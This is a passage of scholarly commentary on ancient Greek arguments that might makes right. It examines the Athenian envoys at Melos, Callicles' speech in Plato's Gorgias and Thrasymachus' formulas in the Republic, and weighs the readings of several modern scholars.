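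James finds two further faults in the kidnapper's speech. The kidnapper treats his own behaviour as a fixed fact and the parents' as a choice, so only the parents have to answer for what they do. He also cannot really believe that children should be with their parents, or he would give the child back.

James argues that the envoys do something similar. They urge the Melians to put the safety of their city first, though the only danger to it is the Athenian army. They call ruling the weak a compulsion of nature, but speak of the Melians' "choice". By James's count, they apply Greek words for deliberation to the Melians seven times and never to themselves.

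The count of words is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Athenian assembly had already decided to send the fleet, and the talks were about what the Melians would do. Even in a fair negotiation, the side that has made its offer talks mostly about the other side's decision. But James's main point does not depend on the count. If human nature excuses Athenian aggression, it equally excuses the Melians for refusing to submit, as Hermocrates and Diodotus both imply. Yet the envoys blame them for refusing, warning them against folly and a shame worse than bad luck could bring (5.111.3).

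James also accuses the envoys of hypocrisy. They tell a small city that it is senseless to resist a much larger force, but the Athenians were famous for having done so against Persia in 490 and 480. In Aeschylus' *Persians* (472), about three hundred Greek ships defeat a Persian fleet of at least a thousand. Modern historians think the Persian numbers are exaggerated, but Athenians believed them. The Athenian speakers at Sparta boasted that their fathers had run risks for a city that survived on slender hopes (1.74.3). A funeral speech by the orator Lysias, from around 390, praises the men who fought at Marathon for not stopping to calculate the dangers. The envoys at Melos had not fought the Persians themselves, but they speak of what "we" did then as readily as of what "we" are doing now (5.89). James contrasts them with the Thebans, who in another of Thucydides' debates refuse to take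 the blame for an earlier government of their city that sided with Persia (3.62).

James seems right that the envoys cannot consistently defend themselves by saying that Athens had no choice and that Melos did. But none of this shows that the Melians should have fought, since a hypocrite's advice can be sound. Parents may be right to pay a ransom even if the kidnapper has no business advising them to.

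### Bosworth's defence of the envoys

Bosworth argues that readers pay too much attention to the morality of empire and too little to the situation on the island. The assembly had voted for the expedition and the generals had their orders, so they could not sail home and tell the voters that conquering Melos would be unjust. Athens had exiled or fined generals for failing in Sicily, and had censured others for agreeing to terms at Potidaea without consulting the assembly. Thomas Hobbes, who translated Thucydides in the seventeenth century, had already remarked that the envoys could discuss only whether the generals would carry out their task by fair means or foul.

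On this view the envoys were trying to prevent a massacre. They spoke bluntly because they were addressing the few men who had most to lose from Athenian rule and had kept the rest of the citizens from hearing the terms. Those terms were not extreme, since the Melians would pay tribute as allies of Athens and keep their land. Bosworth calls the envoys humanitarian only in the sense that they wanted the Melians to accept the best offer they were likely to get.

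He rejects the comparison with the Persian Wars. In 480 Athens had the most formidable navy in Greece and strong allies, and even after a defeat its people could have sailed to a new home in Italy or come to terms. Melos had perhaps 3,000 inhabitants and faced about as many soldiers. A closer parallel is Carystus, a town on the island of Euboea that resisted the Persians in 490 but surrendered after they ravaged its land.

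Bosworth also believes that Thucydides agreed with the envoys about prudence. Thucydides says in his own voice that the cities that revolted from Athens on the promises of the Spartan general Brasidas judged by wishes instead of safe calculation (4.108), much as the envoys say of the Melians. After besieging one of those cities, Scione, the Athenians killed its men and enslaved its women and children, five years before they did the same at Melos.

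This is a good case for thinking that the Melian leaders made a terrible mistake, and that Thucydides thought so too. It also weakens the charge of hypocrisy, since a man could admire the Athenians of 480 and still advise Melos to surrender. But Bosworth is less convincing when he says that the drive to rule is "morally neutral but an irresistible motive force". His evidence is that the envoys, Hermocrates and others said something like it, which shows that the idea was familiar, not that it was true. His argument about the generals' orders counts against the excuse that nature compelled the Athenians. If the generals could not withdraw because they feared the assembly, then the assembly compelled them, and it could have voted differently. As James observes, the envoys never say that they are forced to attack, and they speak throughout as people who approve of the attack.

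### Did they claim to be in the right?

Dionysius of Halicarnassus, a Greek critic who worked in Rome in the first century BC, accuses the Athenian generals in his essay on Thucydides of bringing in a "law of violence and greed", under which the weak must count whatever the stronger wants as just. He found it incredible that Athenians would say such things to fellow Greeks. Bosworth sees this as the start of a long tradition of misreading the Melian dialogue, while James thinks Dionysius was right to find the arguments disgraceful.

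Dionysius had some grounds for his reading. The envoys use the word *nomos*, which for most Greeks meant a rule that people ought to follow as well as one they did follow. When the Melians call them unjust, they reply that the gods do the same thing, and Greeks would normally expect the gods' example to count in someone's favour. The verb that Smith translates as "demand" is *dikaioumen*, which shares a root with the Greek word for "just" and often means to claim something as one's right.

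James adds that the envoys do make moral claims of another kind. They insist that the Melians should value safety above honour, and in his view even the principle that might excludes right is a moral position. This seems true, but telling the weak to think of their safety does not imply that the strong are entitled to rule them, just as telling someone to hand his purse to a robber does not imply that the robber deserves the money.

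Dionysius' sentence also makes justice for the weak the will of the stronger, which would mean that the Melians do wrong by refusing to submit. The envoys call their resistance foolish, arrogant and shameful, but never unjust.

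## Why does Callicles call domination just by nature?

Callicles claims that any man or city superior to its neighbours has a right to rule them, whereas the envoys at Melos never claimed a right to the island. He makes the claim in a long speech in Plato's *Gorgias* (482c–486d), after Socrates has refuted Callicles' guest Gorgias and Gorgias' pupil Polus. Callicles thinks both men lost because they were too embarrassed to say what they believed.

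### How Polus lost the argument

Polus had claimed that anyone would rather do wrong than suffer it. His example of a happy man was Archelaus, a king of Macedon who had committed terrible crimes and gone unpunished. But Polus admitted that doing wrong is more shameful than suffering it, and Socrates used this to refute him. Roberts, in *Callicles’ Critique & the Argumentative Structure of Plato’s Gorgias*, sets out the reasoning. One thing is more shameful than another only if it is more painful or worse, so doing wrong must be more painful or worse than suffering it. It is not more painful, since a thief suffers less than the man he robs. Therefore it is worse, and Socrates concludes that nobody would prefer it.

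Socrates adds that a wrongdoer should hurry to the judge as a sick man hurries to the doctor, and that anyone who wants to hurt a criminal enemy should help him escape trial. Callicles asks whether Socrates is joking and says that if he is serious, people have been living upside down.

According to Callicles, whatever is worse is by nature also more shameful, and suffering wrong is worse than doing it. Doing wrong is more shameful only by convention. He complains that when someone speaks of convention, Socrates questions him as if he had spoken of nature, and the other way round. Roberts shows that Socrates' refutation of Polus fails if Socrates did this, because the principle linking shame to harm would concern natural shame, while Polus had conceded only that doing wrong is shameful by convention. It would be like arguing that heavy books are tiring to carry, that a short novel about grief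 is heavy, and that the novel is therefore tiring to carry.

It is less clear that Polus lost this way. He never mentions nature or convention, and Roberts agrees with James Doyle that Callicles reads too much into Polus's answers. Polus had accepted that laws and customs are fine only because they are pleasant or beneficial (474e). A simpler explanation is that Socrates never settles who suffers the harm. Theft may be shameful because it hurts the victim and frightens the neighbours, but it does not follow that theft is bad for the thief, which is what Polus denied.

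Even if Callicles' objection succeeds, it does not show that suffering wrong is worse than doing it. He supports that claim mainly with contempt, saying that enduring wrong is fit for a slave, who is better off dead because he cannot protect himself or anyone he cares about. Helplessness is a great evil, but a man strong enough to defend his family has already escaped it and does not need to rob anybody.

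### Laws made by the weak

Callicles next explains why people call doing wrong shameful. The weak, who are the majority, make the laws and hand out praise and blame to suit themselves. To frighten stronger people out of taking more, they call *pleonexia*, the wish to have more than others, shameful and unjust. They are happy with equal shares because they are inferior (483b–c).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Callicles may mainly have democracies in mind. Knoll (2021), in *Sophistic Criticisms of the Rule of Law*, argues that Callicles' target is the democracy of late fifth-century Athens, where the crowd passed laws in its own interest, and that Callicles seems to use *nomoi* to mean moral rules more than statutes.

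Even if Callicles is right about who made the rules and why, they do not necessarily harm an exceptional man. People who cannot swim have the most to gain from a rule that every ship must carry lifebelts, but the same rule may save a champion swimmer who falls overboard in a storm. A law against assault also protects a strong man when he is ill, old or outnumbered.

Callicles also gives his opponents a similar argument to use against him. Later in the speech he quotes the tragedian Euripides to show that everyone praises the pursuit he is best at and disparages those he is bad at, thinking that he thereby praises himself (484e–485a). He aims this at philosophers, but it applies equally to an able politician who praises the rule of the able. If self-interest discredits the weak when they praise equality, it also discredits the strong when they praise inequality.

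Callicles says the majority use indoctrination as well as threats. "We" take the best and strongest in childhood, as people take young lions, and enslave them with spells and charms, telling them that equal shares are fine and just. But he says a man whose nature is strong enough will shake all this off, trample on our rules and rise up as our master, and natural justice will shine out (483e–484b).

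Callicles counts himself among those who tame the strong. Socrates has just teased him for being in love with the Athenian people and for changing his mind in the assembly whenever they disagree with him (481d–e). Callicles admires the strong man, whom he compares to a lion, but he is beginning a political career that depends on the voters.

It is also doubtful that the man who breaks the spell acts on his nature alone. Athenian boys learned Homer at school, and Homer's heroes fight for the largest share of honour and plunder. A man who rejects the lesson about equal shares may be following another part of his education.

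### Four steps from nature to justice

So far Callicles has argued that ordinary justice serves the weak. To show that another kind of justice favours the strong, he appeals to nature. It is right, he says, for the better to have more than the worse and the abler more than the feebler, and we can see this both among the other animals and in whole cities and peoples (483d). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds a valid argument under the ranting tone. It runs roughly as follows:

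1. By observing nature, we can learn what is just by nature.
2. We can observe nature where moral conventions have no hold, that is, among animals and between cities.
3. There the strong rule the weak and take more than they do.
4. Therefore it is just by nature for the strong to rule the weak and to have more.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but each of them is open to doubt.

Callicles' historical evidence that the strong rule the weak consists of two Persian invasions that failed. Xerxes marched against Greece in 480 BC, and his father Darius had marched against the Scythians north of the Black Sea about thirty years earlier. The Scythians kept retreating until Darius gave up, and the Greeks beat Xerxes' fleet at Salamis and his army at Plataea. Callicles could reply that he only asks by what right the kings marched, and that they need not have won. But if the Greeks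 won because they were stronger, then Xerxes was an inferior attacking his superiors, and his invasion was unjust by Callicles' principle. If Xerxes was stronger, then the strong do not always rule. The Greeks who beat him were also an alliance of small cities, and the weak majority in Athens restrain the strong in much the same way, by acting together.

Callicles chooses his animals selectively. The hawk in Hesiod's fable supports him, but bees and ants work for a common store, and wolves hunt together. Weaker male chimpanzees sometimes join forces to bring down a dominant one. The twentieth-century philosopher Philippa Foot used wolves to support the opposite conclusion, arguing that a wolf that eats the pack's kill without joining the hunt is defective. Like Pheidippides with his roosters, Callicles would have to explain why we should imitate some animals and not others.

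Conventions also govern relations between cities more than Callicles allows. Greek cities swore treaties, protected heralds and returned the enemy's dead. The Persian kings had their own conventions, and in Herodotus' *Histories* Xerxes tells the Persian nobles that in going to war he is following the *nomos* he inherited, not introducing a new one (7.8). If so, his invasion is evidence about Persian custom, and he could order it only because Persian custom had made him king.

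Another difficulty for Callicles is that places without conventions may have no justice at all. Herodotus tells how the Egyptian king Psammetichus had two infants brought up without hearing anyone speak, to find out which language was the oldest. When they said *bekos*, the Phrygian word for bread, he concluded that the Phrygians were an older people than the Egyptians. He assumed that a natural language lay underneath the ones people teach their children. Callicles similarly assumes that a natural justice lies underneath the justice people teach. He cites animals as evidence of it, but Hesiod had concluded that animals have no justice.

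### From "is" to "ought"

Even if the strong did rule everywhere outside human convention, a modern reader would probably object that nothing follows about what is right. David Hume gave the classic statement of this objection in the eighteenth century, arguing that we cannot derive an "ought" from premises that only concern what is the case. Knoll charges Callicles with this fallacy. The charge needs qualifying, because the first premise in the reconstruction above, that nature shows what is just, connects the facts with the conclusion. Callicles can therefore draw his conclusion without committing the fallacy, but he gives no reason to believe the premise.

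Socrates objects to Callicles' account of nature, not to his appeal to it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, such appeals run through almost all of ancient ethics, including Plato's own. Later in the dialogue (507e–508a), Socrates says that partnership, friendship, self-control and justice hold heaven and earth together, which is why the wise call the universe a *kosmos*, or order. He adds that Callicles recommends *pleonexia* because he neglects geometry.

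Socrates' term "geometrical equality" probably means giving people shares in proportion to their merit. If three men share twelve measures of barley, arithmetical equality gives them four each. If their merits are in the ratio three to two to one, geometrical equality gives them six, four and two. Socrates can therefore agree that a better man should have more, but only up to a limit, whereas Callicles' strong man takes whatever he can.

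But Socrates' picture of nature is also selective. Nature includes hawks that eat nightingales as well as stars that keep to their courses, and in this passage he does not explain why people should imitate the stars rather than the hawks.

The argument is more vulnerable in its use of the word "nature", which can mean whatever happens when nobody interferes. We can observe that the strong often take from the weak in this sense of nature, but it is hard to believe that whatever happens is just, since plagues happen too. "Nature" can also mean what a thing is like when it develops well, as it is an acorn's nature to become an oak although most acorns rot. Nature in this sense is a more plausible guide, but watching who defeats whom cannot show us what it is for a human being to develop well. Callicles needs the first sense for his evidence and the second for his conclusion, so his argument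 seems to depend on a switch similar to the one he accuses Socrates of making between two senses of "shameful".

### A law of nature

Callicles says that Xerxes and Darius act according to the nature of justice "and follow the law of nature", though perhaps not the law that we make (483e). The post *greek of week nomos and physis pt 3* (2007) describes this as the first use of the term "law of nature", and a paradoxical one. Callicles has just told Socrates that nature and *nomos* are mostly opposed, and now he speaks of nature's *nomos*. W. R. M. Lamb notes in his translation of Plato's *Gorgias* (1925) that *nomos* had so far meant man-made law or convention, and that Callicles boldly stretches it to cover any general rule or principle.

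The phrase "law of nature" now suggests a later idea. The Stoics, a school of philosophers founded around 300 BC, believed in a natural law, based on reason, that applies to all human beings, and medieval Christian thinkers developed the idea. That law forbids a strong man to rob a weak one, whereas Callicles' law gives the strong man a right to do so, and he does not derive it from reason.

People can break Callicles' law of nature, unlike a scientific law such as the law of gravity. He thinks that the Athenians break it whenever they make an able man accept an equal share. The envoys at Melos meant something closer to a scientific law when they said that gods and men always rule where they can.

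It is hard for Callicles to learn the law of nature by observation. If the law had no exceptions, the Athenian majority could not be breaking it. If it does have exceptions, we need a reason to treat Xerxes as obeying nature and the Athenian majority as defying it, since both are examples of what human beings do. Callicles calls the laws of the majority "against nature", but he cannot establish this by pointing out that they restrain the strong, because he still has to prove that such restraint is wrong.

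### Heracles and the cattle

Callicles next cites Pindar's line about *nomos* as "king of all". Pindar goes on to say that *nomos* makes the most violent act just, and offers as proof Heracles' theft of the monster Geryon's cattle. Callicles admits that he does not know the poem well. He takes it to mean that Heracles could drive off the cattle without buying them or receiving them as a gift because everything that belongs to the inferior and weaker belongs by nature to the superior and stronger (484b–c).

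Here Callicles quotes a line in praise of *nomos* to support nature against *nomos*. He can do this only if Pindar meant the law of nature. *ΝΟΜΟΣ Ο ΠAΝΤΩΝ ΒΑΣΙΛΕΥΣ* (Stefou, 2015) lists many other proposed meanings, including fate, the will of Zeus, custom, and the attitudes that a community has come to accept. Herodotus took the word to mean custom when he used the line to sum up his story about funeral rites. On that reading, Heracles' theft is just because people have come to accept it. If Pindar meant the will of Zeus, the theft is just because a god approves of it. Neither reading gives the strong a right based on their strength.

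Until 1961, when Edgar Lobel published a papyrus that added more than twenty lines, scholars knew the poem only from Plato's quotation and an ancient commentator who continued it. Sententiae Antiquae's *Custom, Violence, and Law* (2022) translates a line that Callicles leaves out, in which Heracles drives the cattle to the gates of Eurystheus. In the legend Eurystheus is a feeble king whom Heracles, the strongest of men, has to serve. So Heracles stole the cattle on the orders of a weaker man and handed them over to him. If the property of the inferior belonged to the superior, Heracles could have kept the cattle and taken Eurystheus' kingdom as well.

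The best manuscripts of the *Gorgias* scramble Pindar's phrase so that *nomos* seems to do violence to what is most just. Most scholars blame a copyist, but some think Plato deliberately made Callicles misquote it. Stefou sides with the majority and proposes that Plato is playing on Pindar's verb, which can mean either "make just" or "bring to justice". Callicles would then be unknowingly quoting a law that punishes the most violent acts. The proposal is ingenious, but Socrates never mentions the double meaning.

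### Advice to a philosopher

The rest of the speech, more than half of it, is an attack on philosophy. Callicles thinks philosophy is charming in a boy but ruins a man who continues with it too long. A grown man who still philosophizes reminds him of one who lisps, and he thinks both deserve a whipping. He warns Socrates that if someone dragged him off to prison on a false charge, he would stand there dizzy and gaping, and would have to die if his accuser asked for the death penalty (486a–b). An Athenian jury condemned Socrates to death in 399, so Plato's first readers knew that Callicles was right about the danger.

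Callicles' practical advice does not match his picture of the lion. He complains that philosophers do not know their city's laws or how to speak to people in private and public business (484d). He tells Socrates to imitate men who have money, a good reputation and many other advantages (486d). But a man who tramples on the laws has little need to study them, and he cannot count on a good reputation among the people he enslaves. The advice suits an ambitious Athenian who intends to work within the democracy. Callicles does not say when such a man should give up courting the voters and rule them.

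### Immoralist or aristocrat?

Many readers consider Callicles a radical. He calls ordinary justice a trick that the weak play on the strong, and later he says that the superior man should let his appetites grow as large as possible and satisfy them. Friedrich Nietzsche, who was a professor of Greek before he became known as a philosopher, admired much in this sort of thinking, and Knoll regards Callicles as a model for Nietzsche's account of how the weak came to praise moderation and justice. But in *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), Nietzsche describes a slave revolt by the weak, who overturn their masters' values, whereas in Callicles' speech the slave who revolts is the strong man.

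The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents Callicles as less new than he sounds. He despises the sophists, and his view that better men deserve more is a "feral variant" of an old aristocratic tradition found in Homer and the poet Theognis. Homer's warriors believed that the best fighter should get the best cut of meat. On this reading, Callicles uses the fashionable contrast between nature and convention to defend these older values. That explains why he calls domination just, since someone who rejected morality altogether would have no use for the word.

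In Homer, however, a hero's larger share depends on custom and repays a service. The army in the *Iliad* awards its heroes their prizes, and the Lycian prince Sarpedon says that he and his friend Glaucus must fight in the front line because their people give them the best seats and the fullest cups (12.310–321). Callicles keeps the larger share but not the service, so he cannot rely on the authority of the old tradition without explaining why the service no longer matters.

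Knoll also calls Callicles an aristocratic thinker but places him closer to Plato. He argues that Callicles defends a natural right of the better, not of the stronger as most scholars hold, because when Socrates asks who the strong are, Callicles says he means people with intelligence and courage. Plato's *Republic* likewise gives power to the few best citizens. But Plato's rulers must also be just and moderate and must govern for the good of everyone, whereas Callicles' rulers govern for their own benefit.

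This fits Callicles' later answers well, but it weakens the argument of his speech. Xerxes inherited his throne, and the examples from nature, such as a wolf driving a weaker wolf off a carcass, show strength rather than wisdom. If Callicles means that the wise and brave should rule, he needs different evidence.

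## What does Thrasymachus mean by "the advantage of the stronger"?

Callicles thinks that the weak invented ordinary justice to hold down the strong, whereas Thrasymachus thinks that the strong profit from it at the expense of the weak. In Plato's *Republic*, Thrasymachus breaks into a conversation in which Socrates has found fault with two accounts of justice. Cephalus accepted that it means telling the truth and paying one's debts, and Polemarchus said that it means helping friends and harming enemies. Thrasymachus tells Socrates to stop asking questions and say what justice is, and forbids him to call it the beneficial or the advantageous (336c–d). Once the others have promised to pay him, Thrasymachus says that justice is "nothing other than the advantage of the stronger" (338c).

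Socrates pretends to take this literally. Polydamas, a champion of the pancration (a mixture of boxing and wrestling), is stronger than anyone present, and beef is good for his body, so Socrates asks whether beef is also advantageous and just for the rest of them. Thrasymachus is disgusted and explains that he was talking about political power.

### Every government makes its own laws

Thrasymachus says that some cities are tyrannies, some are democracies and some are aristocracies, and that the ruling group in each is the stronger. Each group makes laws to its own advantage, tells its subjects that obeying them is just, and punishes anyone who disobeys. He concludes that justice is the same thing in every city, the advantage of the established regime (338e–339a). This is meant to explain his first formula, that justice is the advantage of the stronger.

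Thrasymachus doesn't give examples of such laws, but we can supply some. Democratic Athens paid poor citizens to sit on juries and made rich ones pay to maintain warships. An oligarchy might keep men without land out of office, and a tyrant might forbid his subjects to carry weapons. In each city, a man who obeys the laws benefits the people in power, and they call him just for obeying.

According to *Thrasymachus on Justice, Rulers, and Laws in Republic I* (Everson 2020), Thrasymachus argues that just acts benefit the rulers because it is just to obey the laws and rulers always make laws that benefit themselves. This conclusion is weaker than his phrase "nothing other than the advantage of the stronger" suggests, because an act can benefit the rulers without being required by justice. A farmer who sends the tyrant a fat pig that no law demands benefits the tyrant, but it would not have been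 unjust to keep the pig. Everson therefore reads the formula as a description of something true of all just acts rather than an account of what makes them just.

Xenophon, another follower of Socrates, tells a story that raises a similar suspicion about law (*Memorabilia* 1.2.40–46). Alcibiades, not yet twenty, asks his guardian Pericles, the leading politician in Athens, what a law is. Pericles says that laws are the rules that the majority approve in their assembly. Alcibiades asks about oligarchies and tyrannies, and Pericles concedes that whatever the ruling power decides and orders is a law, even if the ruler is a tyrant. Alcibiades then asks whether it is force when the stronger makes the weaker do what he wants without persuading him. Pericles agrees that it is, and takes back his claim that a tyrant's orders are law when they are imposed without persuasion. He concedes the same about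 the orders of oligarchs, and finally about rules that a democratic majority imposes on the rich without persuading them.

Xenophon recorded this in the fourth century as a story people told, so it may not be true. The story covers the same kinds of government as Thrasymachus' speech, and in both the stronger impose rules on the weaker. But Alcibiades argues that an order should not be called law if the ruler relies on force, which suggests that real law needs the consent of the people under it. Thrasymachus does not dispute the rulers' claim that their orders are just, and asks who gains when people obey them.

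### Rulers who make mistakes

Socrates' first serious objection (339b–e) uses three claims that Thrasymachus accepts:

1. It is just for subjects to do whatever their rulers command.
2. What is just is to the rulers' advantage.
3. Rulers sometimes make mistakes and command what harms them.

These claims cannot all be true. In 415 BC the Athenian people voted to send a fleet to conquer Sicily, and two years later they had lost almost the whole fleet. Athens was a democracy, so the people were its rulers, and an oarsman who reported for duty obeyed them and helped to harm them. By the first claim he acted justly, but by the second he did not.

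Polemarchus thinks this settles the matter. Cleitophon, another listener, replies that Thrasymachus meant that justice is whatever the stronger *believes* to be to his advantage (340b). On that view the oarsman acted justly, because the voters expected to gain from the conquest. Socrates is willing to let Thrasymachus amend his claim this way, but Thrasymachus refuses.

*Justice Is the Advantage of the Stronger* (Ackah 2025) explains that Thrasymachus rejects Cleitophon's amendment because it diminishes the stronger, whose superiority over the weak lies partly in competence. Another reason may be that the amendment leaves him with little to say. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it would in effect make his second claim the same as his first, so that justice would be whatever the rulers command. Thrasymachus wants to tell just people that somebody else is profiting from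 them, but this would no longer follow, since a foolish ruler may gain nothing from his subjects' loyalty.

Thrasymachus gives up the third claim instead, although it seems the most obvious of the three. When a doctor misjudges a case, people say that the doctor made a mistake. But Thrasymachus says that, strictly speaking, the man is not a doctor insofar as he makes that mistake, because his knowledge has failed him. He says the same of someone who gets a calculation wrong. No craftsman makes mistakes as a craftsman, so a ruler in the strict sense never makes them either. Such a ruler always decrees what is best for himself, and his subjects must do it (340d–341a).

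Thrasymachus's claim that a ruler in the strict sense never makes mistakes is less silly than it may sound. Everson mentions that some Greek medical writers also thought of skill in a way that ruled out error. Ackah compares the claim to calling someone an A-student for her usual standard of work, without denying that she has bad days. But Ackah also notices that a doctor's skill lies in treating patients and an accountant's in keeping accounts, not in promoting their own interests. So even if a strict ruler never makes a mistake in ruling, Thrasymachus needs a further premise that ruling well means ruling for one's own benefit. Socrates then attacks this premise by arguing that every craft serves the people or things in its care.

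Everson mainly objects that Thrasymachus changes the subject without noticing. He begins with the people who hold power in real cities and ends with experts who may be very rare. C. D. C. Reeve had argued that Thrasymachus was thinking of experts all along and spoke loosely at first. Everson replies by comparing Thrasymachus with Nicias, a general in Plato's *Laches*, who defines courage as a kind of knowledge. When someone objects that lions would then not be courageous, Nicias immediately agrees that they are not. Thrasymachus, by contrast, readily admits that rulers make mistakes, and takes it back only when he sees what follows. Everson seems right, since a man who had always believed that rulers cannot make mistakes would have said so when Socrates asked.

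The new claim is also harder to apply. The oarsman would have to work out whether the Sicilian expedition would benefit the Athenian people before he knew whether the order to row came from a ruler in the strict sense. Thrasymachus also loses much of his evidence, because he had appealed to what every government can be seen to do, and almost all governments make mistakes.

The idea of an expert ruler is nevertheless important in the rest of the *Republic*, where the rulers of Plato's ideal city are philosophers who know what is good for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it striking that Thrasymachus, rather than Socrates, introduces this idea.

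### The shepherd and the tyrant

Thrasymachus responds to the argument about crafts by asking Socrates whether he has a nurse. She ought to wipe his nose, he says, since she has not even taught him to tell the shepherd from the sheep (343a). Shepherds, he says, fatten their flocks for their masters and themselves, not for the good of the sheep, and rulers think of their subjects in the same way. He concludes with his third formula, that justice is really "another's good", the advantage of the stronger and the ruler, and that it harms the person who obeys and serves (343c).

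Ackah points out that sheep do benefit from a shepherd, who feeds them and keeps the wolves away. Rulers may likewise govern competently, and even protect their subjects, entirely for their own profit. So showing that a law against burglary makes ordinary people safer does not refute Thrasymachus, since a tyrant has his own reasons to protect savings he can later tax.

Thrasymachus then says that in private life, when a just man and an unjust man dissolve a business partnership, the just man always gets less. If they own equal estates, the just man pays more tax, and when the city hands something out, the unjust man gets more of it. A just man who holds public office neglects his own affairs, takes nothing from the treasury and annoys his friends by refusing to do them illegal favours.

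Thrasymachus's clearest example of successful injustice is tyranny. People punish and despise a man who robs a temple or breaks into a house. But when a tyrant takes sacred and private property all at once and enslaves the citizens too, everyone calls him happy and blessed. Thrasymachus says people condemn injustice because they are afraid of suffering it, not of doing it (344c). In the *Gorgias*, Polus admires King Archelaus of Macedon for much the same kind of successful injustice.

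### Where the formulas conflict

Thrasymachus calls tyranny the most complete form of injustice (344a). Yet if justice is simply the advantage of the stronger, a tyrant who robs his subjects would be acting justly, because he is stronger than they are and he profits. Under the third formula he acts unjustly, because only he gains. The table compares this case with others that Thrasymachus mentions.

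| Act | Does the person in power gain? | Does someone other than the agent gain? | Thrasymachus' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A subject obeys a law that a tyrant made for his own profit | Yes | Yes, the tyrant | Just |
| A tyrant robs his subjects | Yes | No | Unjust |
| An honest official neglects his estate and takes nothing from the treasury | No | Yes, the city | Just |
| A corrupt official does his friends illegal favours | Yes, if they repay him | Yes, his friends | Unjust |

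The second and third cases count against the first formula if we treat it as a definition. Thrasymachus could say that in a democracy the people are the stronger and the honest official is only their servant, but this reply does not cover the tyrant. The fourth case counts against the third formula, because the corrupt official benefits other people and still acts unjustly. The verdicts fit the ordinary Greek idea of justice, which stresses law and fair shares.

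### Definitions or slogans?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six groups of scholars who try to explain what Thrasymachus meant. Some, including George Hourani, think he was a legal conventionalist who held that justice is obedience to whatever laws a city has. This reading fits Thrasymachus's remarks about governments and his agreement that subjects ought to obey their rulers. Everson shows that it also fits Thrasymachus's admission that rulers make some laws badly, since a law that fails to serve its maker's purpose can still be a law.

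But a conventionalist should have welcomed Cleitophon's suggestion, which would have made justice whatever the rulers command. Conventionalism also doesn't explain why Thrasymachus calls the tyrant unjust, since a tyrant makes the laws and could pass one letting him take his subjects' property. Everson thinks that Thrasymachus remains a conventionalist even when he brings in the strict ruler, because what is just still depends on which laws that ruler makes. Everson argues that Thrasymachus quietly drops the view only when he calls justice another's good.

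G. B. Kerferd and Peter Nicholson start from the third formula. On their reading, Thrasymachus is an egoist who thinks that each person should pursue his own good, and that justice gets in the way because it serves other people. This reading best explains the partnership, the taxes and the tyrant. The first two formulas describe the case where the just person is a subject and the other person is his ruler. However, Thrasymachus speaks of another's good only once in the argument, while Wedgwood counts four statements of the first formula. The corrupt official's favours also show that benefiting others is not enough to make an act just, so the third formula needs some qualification too.

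Wedgwood (2017), in *The Coherence of Thrasymachus*, argues that Thrasymachus' beliefs fit together and reflect the lawless desires that Plato later ascribes to tyrants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wedgwood takes "the stronger" to mean stronger than the person who is acting. Nobody is stronger than himself, so whenever someone acts justly, someone else must benefit. The first formula then implies the third. When the tyrant robs his subjects, he benefits no one stronger than himself, so the robbery is not just.

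This is the neatest way to reconcile the formulas, but Thrasymachus never says "stronger than the agent". He introduces the stronger as the group that rules the city, whoever is acting. Wedgwood's restriction also oddly implies that a man with no superior can never act justly, even if he keeps his promises. Ackah objects that a ruler might obey his own laws for his own advantage, to look respectable.

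Ackah thinks the formulas never conflicted. In the Greek sentence at 343c, "the advantage of the stronger and the ruler" directly follows "another's good" and explains it. On this reading, the other person is always the stronger one, and a ruler is only one example. A cheating partner or a tax evader can be stronger than his victim in a different way. But a rich farmer also acts justly when he repays the grain he borrowed from a poor neighbour, and in most ways he is the stronger of the two. Thrasymachus avoids cases like this by pairing his just men with unjust ones ready to exploit them.

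Another possibility is that Thrasymachus was not trying to define justice. Rachel Barney, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, takes his formulas as debunking slogans. On her reading, he accepts the traditional idea of justice and attacks the assumption that it is good for the just person. "The advantage of the stronger" is a claim about who makes the rules and uses talk of justice to control others, while "another's good" is a claim about who benefits when people follow them. Someone might similarly call a lottery "nothing but a tax on hope" without supposing that this is what the word "lottery" means. Barney compares her reading with Anderson's, which treats Thrasymachus' account as a genealogy, a story about where an idea comes from that makes people think less of it.

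This seems the best explanation of most of what Thrasymachus says. It allows him to call the tyrant unjust in the ordinary sense and still admire him. But it does not explain why he insists that rulers never make mistakes. If he meant only that laws usually serve the people who make them, he could have kept his claim while admitting that some laws do not. Barney answers that Thrasymachus offers the first formula as a thesis for Socrates to attack, so it ought to hold up as a definition. Barney adds that he may not be very good at this kind of debate, because he teaches speechmaking.

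Scholars also disagree about whether the slogans recommend anything. Ackah thinks that Thrasymachus is describing society and shows little interest in the moral lesson. When Socrates asks whether he really believes that the unjust life is better, Thrasymachus replies that it makes no difference whether he does (349a). But he also tells Socrates that injustice is good judgment and justice is "high-minded simplicity" (348c–d), which clearly implies that anyone who wants to live well should be unjust.

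The surviving writings of the historical Thrasymachus do not settle the question. In a fragment cited by Knoll, Thrasymachus calls justice the greatest of human goods and complains that people make no use of it and the gods take no notice. Someone who said this could still think that just people always lose, but would be unlikely to call the tyrant blessed, as Plato's Thrasymachus does.

Everson believes that Plato made Thrasymachus inconsistent on purpose. Zygmuntowicz, in *Thrasymachus of Chalcedon on the Platonic stage*, thinks that Plato was mocking Thrasymachus's style, and notes that Plato's late dialogue the *Laws* (714b–d) states the same thesis quite clearly. There an unnamed group says that a democracy or a tyrant, once in power, makes laws chiefly to stay there. This version concerns what rulers aim at, so it holds even if they sometimes fail. If Plato could state the view so well,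 he probably knew that his Thrasymachus was defending it badly.

### What Thrasymachus takes for granted

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the debunking works only with two assumptions about what is good for people. Thrasymachus assumes that the goods that matter are wealth, power and the pleasures they provide, and that these goods are zero-sum, so one person can gain only what another loses. Plato's brother Glaucon relies on similar assumptions in Book 2, when he restates the case for injustice.

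The partnership shows how the zero-sum assumption works. If two merchants make a profit of 100 drachmas and share it fairly, each gets 50. If one of them cheats and takes 70, the other gets 30, so the cheat gains the 20 drachmas that his partner loses. In a case like this, whatever a just man gives up goes to somebody else, so justice benefits others and leaves the just man worse off.

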